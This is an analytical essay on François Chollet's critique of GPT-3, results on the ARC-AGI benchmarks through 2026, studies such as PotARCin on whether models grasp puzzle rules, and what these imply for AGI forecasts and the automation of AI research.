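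Synthetic puzzles are a bigger problem. Entrants in 2024 could train on a collection of 400,000 machine-generated puzzles, a thousand times as many as the 400 in Chollet's training set, and on a program that produces endless new examples of those 400. Vahdati and colleagues note that NVARC needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's own competition therefore rewarded something close to what he meant by buying skill with data.

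The results suggest, however, that adapting to each puzzle contributed more than practice and that combining the two worked better than either alone. Systems that could use practice data but did not adapt to the puzzle scored 11% or less. CompressARC, which adapted without any practice, scored 20–34%, and the ARChitects, who did both, scored 53.5%. The comparison is rough because these systems differ in many other ways and did not all face the same puzzles.

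*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the large commercial models may have done well on ARC through practice rather than adaptation. A developer can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The hidden puzzles would then resemble something in the training data. The paper's authors believe this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, the paper describes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

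That shows that Gemini had been exposed to ARC data, but not that Google trained it on millions of imitations. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were better evidence for the suspicion. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both older tests and 7.8% on the new one, as one would expect from a model trained on grid puzzles but not on games. But some of that gap came from the harness, and Astra closed most of the rest within two months.

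Astra may have practised too. The ARC Prize Foundation released 25 demonstration games in March 2026, and a developer could have generated thousands more like them. OpenAI has not published what Astra trained on. However, the hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, and the Foundation found that preparation for particular games transferred badly. With a harness that researchers had built using a few public games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another. This makes it less likely that practice explains Astra's performance, but doesn't rule it out, because training on a wide variety of games would probably transfer better than a handmade harness.

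### What the cost shows

High costs suggest brute force. At about $4,500 a puzzle, o3's best run would have cost some $450,000 for 100 puzzles that most people can do in half a minute each. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better for about a 390th of the price. Vahdati and colleagues warn that much of this saving came from making fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle. This shows that later models could get the answer without so many attempts, though it doesn't mean that o3 was efficient.

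People are far more efficient than Astra in both money and energy. Astra's games cost about $340 to $475 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize calculates that the electricity to run a brain for the length of a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The 2019 formula leaves out this kind of efficiency, though. A critic who says that Astra learned a game from few actions but with too much computation is using a broader standard than the one critics applied to GPT-3. The broader standard may be better, but it would be unfair to apply it only to the newer systems, since answering an ARC puzzle directly with GPT-3 takes very little computation.

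### Whether the models have learned the rule

A model can produce the right grid for the wrong reason, as Beger, Mitchell and their colleagues found with ConceptARC puzzles. *PotARCin*, from Mitchell's group in 2026, takes this further. It gives a model the usual demonstrations and then asks it, in separate conversations, to do five things with the rule:

- write a program that carries it out;
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
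- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

On the 400 public training puzzles, the three proprietary models in the study (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) produced the right output grid 84–89% of the time. The study also used five other tests, most of which someone who understood the puzzle should pass. The three models and two open models passed all five on only 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the group made by hand, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

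Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than their scores on the separate tests would predict if the results were independent, because a puzzle that was easy in one form tended to be easy in the others. The group also had GPT-5.4 repeat the tests on 20 puzzles. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one test repeated five times. So using the rule in different ways is harder than using it in one way, but most of the failures would have shown up anyway because the model is unreliable even when it repeats the same test.

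*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict their own correct programs, which agreed with only 21% of their wrong answers on the public puzzles. That figure is low almost by definition, because a correct program can hardly agree with a wrong answer. Each test also begins in a fresh conversation, so the model has to work out the rule again, whereas a person would remember it. The contradictions may therefore show that a model finds the rule in one conversation and misses it in another, which would be a different weakness from knowing a rule and being unable to apply it.

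The more serious gap is that nobody gave the five tests to ordinary people for comparison. Many of them could not write a program for any puzzle. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and all of them are older than Astra. The study does establish that a model can score near 90% on ARC-AGI-1 without reliably grasping the rules, especially on new puzzles. That is a problem for anyone who treats the high scores as proof of general intelligence, and equally for Chollet's claim that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of fluid reasoning, which rests on the same scores.

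### A comparison that would separate the readings

The systems that passed ARC had more pretraining than GPT-3, a new kind of training and more time to work on each puzzle, and often practice on similar puzzles as well. An experimenter would have to vary these separately to find out what each contributed. They could pretrain networks of several sizes on the same kind of text, with everything resembling ARC removed, then give them identical reasoning training on mathematics and programming but no grid puzzles or games. They would then test the networks on games that people made after the training, and score them by the number of actions they took.

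If success depends on adaptation, all the networks should do badly without reasoning, and a small network with reasoning should do nearly as well as a large one. If it depends on pretraining, the benefit of reasoning should grow steeply with the size of the network and the amount of text it was trained on. If every network fails until it has been trained on similar games, the recent scores reflect skill gained from training on similar tasks, and neither pretraining nor reasoning has produced much general learning ability.

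No such experiment has appeared. The companies that could afford it do not publish their training data, and the published comparisons vary several things at once. The ARC Prize 2026 contest may supply a small part of the answer, because its winners have to release their systems. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won the first interim ARC-AGI-3 prize, which covered entries up to 30 June, with a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. Final results are scheduled for 4 December 2026. If a small model did well without training on imitations of the contest's games, it would be hard to attribute its success to the size of its pretraining.

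## From the critique to forecasts of general intelligence

Chollet's argument that skill gained from data is not intelligence concerns how to judge existing systems, not what people will build or when. A sceptic who predicts a late date for general intelligence because of GPT-3's shortcomings has to assume things that Chollet's 2019 paper does not establish.

### The missing premises

The step from "GPT-3 is not intelligent in this sense" to "general intelligence is not near" needs three premises:

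1. General intelligence requires efficient skill acquisition.
2. Larger networks of GPT-3's kind, trained on more text, will not acquire skills efficiently.
3. The idea that would make machines do so is not close.

Chollet's paper supports the first premise, though largely by definition. Irpan defines AGI only by the work a system can do, regardless of how much data it needed to learn that work, so the first premise may be false for a forecast like his.

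The choice of definition can decide whether AGI is far away or already here. Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Those based on skill acquisition, a psychological profile of abilities or levels of capability did not, and economic definitions needed evidence about jobs. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone. The sources were from 2024 and 2025, so the verdict on skill acquisition predates Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

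The 2019 argument is relevant to the second premise but does not settle it. If unlimited data can produce skill without intelligence, then rising skill is not evidence of rising intelligence. This removes a reason to think scaling works without showing that it fails. To argue that scaling fails, Chollet relied on his separate theory that a neural network is a smooth curve and can generalize only locally. As an example from 2024, he told Patel that language models could decode a message whose letters had all been shifted three or five places along the alphabet, because those shifts are common on the web, but failed with an unusual shift such as nine. A model that had learned the general procedure would handle any shift equally well.

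The example supports the second premise for the models of that time. But in the same conversation Chollet accepted that language models generalize to some degree, because they have to compress what they learn. When Patel suggested that the models covered the earliest part of a spectrum leading to general intelligence, he answered, "I think so." It was a passing remark, and he still thought their design limited them. But if they are on that spectrum, the second premise becomes a claim about how far scaling can take them, which the lookup table example can't establish.

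Nothing in the 2019 argument bears on the third premise. A missing idea may be a century away, or it may be in a paper that few people have read. The following sum shows how much depends on this. Let *s* be the chance that scaling is enough to produce general intelligence, *a* the chance that it does so by some date if it is enough, and *q* the chance that people find and build the missing idea by that date if it is not. Then:

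```
chance of general intelligence by the date = s × a + (1 − s) × q
```

Suppose that *a* is 80%, and that the critique of GPT-3 persuades somebody to lower *s* from 50% to 10%.

| | Missing idea probably distant (*q* = 10%) | Missing idea probably close (*q* = 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critique | 45% | 75% |
| After the critique | 17% | 71% |

The numbers are invented, but similar numbers would give the same pattern. The critique changes the forecast substantially for someone who already thinks the missing idea is distant, but hardly at all for someone who thinks it is close.

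### Who drew the inference

Chollet's statements from 2020 mostly stop at the second premise. He expected larger models to have GPT-3's flaws, and his one dated forecast from that year, that nobody would fully solve ARC within ten years, predated GPT-3. By June 2024 he was making broader claims. He told Patel he had been saying for many years that scaling up deep learning would keep bringing benefits but "will not lead to AGI". He also supplied the third premise, saying that the memory was the easy part because it needed only more data, while the architecture that would search and reason was "the very hard and unobvious part".

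The other well-known sceptics of the period had partly different reasons. Melanie Mitchell came closest to the inference in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and one of her examples is the claim that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. Her point resembles Chollet's, but she took it from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had made it about much earlier programs, and she emphasised common sense more than how much data a system needs.

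Marcus and Ernest Davis raised a different objection in an August 2020 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, in which they tested whether GPT-3 understood everyday situations. In one prompt, a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person die. They concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to each other but not how the world works. That would be a serious fault however much text a system was trained on, so their criticism does not depend on the distinction between skill and how efficiently it is acquired.

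Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2020 that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like trying to reach the moon with high-altitude aeroplanes. The comparison expresses the second premise. It also implies that a different approach is needed, but gives no indication of how long it would take to find. LeCun worked on systems that learn how the world behaves by observing it, and he didn't base his argument on ARC or Chollet's definition.

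Surveys do not show how many researchers reasoned as Chollet did. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 AAAI survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. That view matches only the second premise. Voss connects it with diminishing returns from hardware and training data, which someone could believe in without accepting Chollet's definition.

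Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions sound almost the same, but the answers are 69 years apart, so neither date deserves much confidence. Both questions are also about performance, so the answers are not forecasts of AGI as Chollet defines it. No known survey has asked researchers whether they based their dates on this distinction.

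### The claim that OpenAI delayed AGI

In 2024 Chollet went beyond denying that GPT-3 and its successors were a step toward general intelligence, and told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". He said this was because OpenAI had led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and because the excitement over language models had drawn in people and money that could have gone to other approaches. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He said that in 2015 or 2016 perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, but progress was faster because they were exploring more directions.

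The first reason fits GPT-3 poorly, because Brown and colleagues published the sizes of their networks, the make-up of the training data and pages on the model's failures. Mike Knoop, who launched the prize with Chollet, complained in the same interview about missing technical detail, but his examples were the later reports on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

Diversion of effort is a more plausible harm, and no benchmark would reveal it. But Chollet didn't explain how he arrived at five to ten years, and nobody can observe what researchers would have found if GPT-3 had attracted less attention. He also assumes the second premise. If pretrained networks are part of the solution, much of the money spent on them was not diverted. Chollet himself said in the interview that intelligence without an extensive memory would not be much use, and that "we have the memory".

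The claim became harder to defend six months later, when OpenAI announced o3, the first system that Chollet credited with adapting to novel tasks. That system came out of the work on language models, so the work cannot have delayed progress much, unless other approaches would have produced such a system years earlier. Voss repeated the claim in October 2026 as a reason to expect AGI later.

### The claim that progress stalled

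In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues wrote that progress towards AGI "had stalled" from 2020 to early 2024, while systems gained skill but not generality. Their main evidence is that the best score on ARC's private puzzles rose only from 20% to 33% in that time.

That record could not have shown an improvement in the leading language models, because the contest excluded them. Entries had to run without internet access on a single graphics processor, with 12 hours and about $10 of computation for 100 puzzles. Scores from prompting language models directly are more relevant. Chollet told Patel that people tried GPT-3 on the public puzzles around the time of its release and that it scored zero. On the public evaluation set, GPT-4 got just under 4% on its first try in 2023, and GPT-4o got 9% in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 21% later that year. So the scores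 were close to flat for most of the period, and they began to rise around when Chollet and colleagues say the stall ended.

Even if the critique is right, general intelligence may have come closer. Chollet had recommended program search guided by neural networks since 2019, so by his own account the main idea already existed, but no network was good enough at suggesting programs. Chollet and colleagues say that language models able to write code made this kind of search more efficient from 2023 onwards. Those models came from the scaling that they describe as a stall, although in 2024 searches through handwritten operations still did about as well with the same amount of computation.

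Lack of attention may also explain part of the stall. Knoop said that before the prize, very few of the people he asked in the AI community had heard of ARC. The prize then attracted 1,430 teams, which submitted 17,789 entries, and the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5% in five months. However, Chollet said that the big laboratories had already tried ARC and had not published their bad results. If he was right, the people with the most resources had tried and failed, which is better evidence of a missing idea than the contest scores are.

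### How Chollet's forecasts fared

In the 2024 interview, Patel described a forecast by his friends in the field that came close to a direct test of the third premise. They agreed that scaling alone was not enough, but thought the missing part would be fairly simple to add within a couple of years, by using reinforcement learning to teach a large model to reason. Chollet, who thought that part was the hard one, answered, "That's an empirical question so we'll see."

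On ARC-AGI-1, Patel's friends were right about the method and the timing. As far as outsiders know, o3 was a language model trained in roughly the way they had described. Chollet can still say that ARC-AGI-1 was a minimal test and that most of the distance to general intelligence remains. But a version of the missing part, which he had called "everything", appeared within six months.

He made several other forecasts that people can check. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* reports the one from 2021, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports the one from 2026. Later scores are in ARC Prize's *Results*.

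| Date | What Chollet expected | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Nobody fully solves ARC within ten years | Several models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026 |
| 2021 | Almost every science becomes a branch of computer science in 10 to 20 years | Open until 2031 at the earliest |
| June 2024 | Probably no language model at 80% on ARC within a year | o3 at 87.5% in December 2024 |
| June 2024 | More software engineers in five years' time | Open until 2029 |
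| Report on the 2024 contest | Every leading system uses program search or something similar within 12 to 24 months | Largely right, if long reasoning counts |
| Spring 2026 | A rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI | From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months |

He was too pessimistic about when machines would pass his tests, but he was right that they would need to do more than answer directly. The fifth row is the most interesting for the third premise. In June 2024 he thought the missing architecture would be very hard to find, but about half a year later he and his colleagues expected every leading company to be using a version of it within two years.

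He changed his mind for the reason he had given in advance. He had told Patel that he would reconsider language models if he saw enough cases of one adapting on the fly to a task that was truly new to it, and that he would consider such a system to be on the path to AGI. Asked whether a model that scored 80% on ARC would put us on track, he said "Quite possibly, yes", as long as its developers had not trained it to anticipate the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which gave him some reason to withhold judgment, but he accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks.

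Chollet has not changed his mind about pretraining. The abstract of Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, opens with the claim that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks falling computing costs drove the breakthroughs of the 2010s and led people to expect AGI from scale. He also thinks the field is now moving to systems that adapt to new problems. He therefore treats o3 and its successors as a break with GPT-3, while others see them as a continuation.

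The forecasts in the table concern tests, jobs and research methods. They show that Chollet thinks machines have come further than he expected in 2024, but none gives a year for AGI, and one can't be derived from them. In a September 2026 post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI. According to TNW, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The word "yet" would have been surprising from either of them in June 2024, when Knoop expected ARC-AGI-1 to take years.

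### A forecaster who moved the other way

Irpan moved his AGI forecast earlier in August 2020, but he still thought AGI was as likely as not to be 25 years away. Chollet could have accepted that forecast without retracting anything he had said about GPT-3, so the two disagreed less than it might seem.

Chollet and Irpan differed over which facts were relevant. Irpan's main reasons concerned data and computation, and GPT-3 could be good evidence on both even if it was as unintelligent as Chollet believed. Irpan's definition also made the third premise less important, because a system could meet it by acquiring many skills separately if there was enough data for each.

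Since then, events have moved faster than Chollet expected, which favours those who shortened their forecasts, though not every short forecast. The Free Press Journal recounts that Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027. People who treat rising skill as a direct measure of approaching general intelligence can predict its arrival too early, which is the error Chollet was warning against.

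### Whether large effects need this kind of intelligence

Most people who want a timeline for AGI want to know when AI will transform the economy or become dangerous. If skill gained from large amounts of training data is enough for that, it could happen soon even if all three premises are true.

Patel pressed Chollet on this for much of the interview. He asked when an employer would notice that a programmer was really a language model. "Probably on the first day," Chollet answered, because programmers deal with new problems all the time. Patel then imagined a company that recorded the screen of every remote worker, trained a model on the recordings and replaced them all. Chollet denied that the result would be intelligent, but he said that with memorization "you can automate almost anything" as long as the work doesn't change, and that there were potentially many such jobs.

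Chollet also expected AI to have large effects. His 2021 forecast about the sciences does not depend on AGI, and in 2026 he said the forecast was "looking obvious by the day". He never used the argument about skill to claim that AI would have little impact, and people who cite it for that purpose are adding a premise of their own.

He did think that change would limit automation. For example, he said a self-driving car from the San Francisco area would fail in New York, and even more so in London, where people drive on the left. But a company can still expand by collecting data in New York and then in London, although the car's inability to adapt makes this slow and expensive.

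Automation therefore depends on how quickly the work changes compared with how quickly developers can retrain the system. If the rules of a job change once a year and retraining takes a month, the system is out of date for about a twelfth of the time, which many employers would tolerate. If each day brings a problem unlike the last, developers can't retrain the system fast enough. Chollet's argument is strong for work that changes this quickly, but it doesn't establish how much of the economy consists of such work.

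### Research on AI as the test case

AI research matters more here than other work because automating parts of it could undermine the third premise. Even if general intelligence needs a new idea that no system trained on existing data could come up with, such systems might still write the code, run the experiments and check the results, leaving people more time to look for the idea.

A simple formula gives the most that this could achieve. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it in no time at all, research goes faster by a factor of:

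```
1 / (1 − f)
```

The factor is about 1.35 when *f* is 26%, 5 when it is 80%, and 20 when it is 95%. If AI did 80% of the work, an idea that would have taken 30 years to find could take six. This assumes that the rest of the work stays the same and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, delays it. It also assumes that the idea comes from doing more research. If it depends on one person seeing the problem differently, faster experiments may help much less.

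Sceptics can reply that skill gained from large amounts of training data is least useful in research. Chollet likes the psychologist Jean Piaget's remark that "intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do", and researchers are often in that position. A system that can only reapply what it has stored will produce more of the research that people already know how to do. On Chollet's view, that could even make things worse, since he thinks too many people are already working on variations of the same thing.

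But a new result does not always require a new way of thinking. Patel argued that scientists mostly recombine existing ideas, and Chollet agreed that interpolation can be creative. He said that even mathematicians proving a theorem rely heavily on intuition and the shape of proofs they have seen before, along with some real search. If so, a system with many stored patterns and some ability to search may be able to do a good deal of research, and the systems of 2026 have both.

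The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If the measure is sound, this is a very fast change in work that Chollet would expect to resist automation. But people still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure is also weak evidence about novelty, because a research company does a lot of routine engineering. Leading 26% of the work also doesn't imply a 1.35-fold speed-up, since supervision takes time.

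In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers from the web. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

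This roughly fits Chollet's distinction, since the part of research that has many worked examples went well and the open-ended part did not. But there were only two cases, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which made them well informed but perhaps hard to please. Both models are also older than Astra, which learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. The rejections also don't show what was missing. An agent may fail at research because it cannot handle novelty, or because it is poor at judging which results are worth having, which people usually learn through years of practice.

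Anthropic's figure and the two case studies can both be right, since a system could lead much of a company's routine research and still be unable to answer an open question to an expert's satisfaction. The forecast depends partly on whether getting better at routine research would also make a system able to answer open questions. ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test AI systems on open-ended innovation and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.
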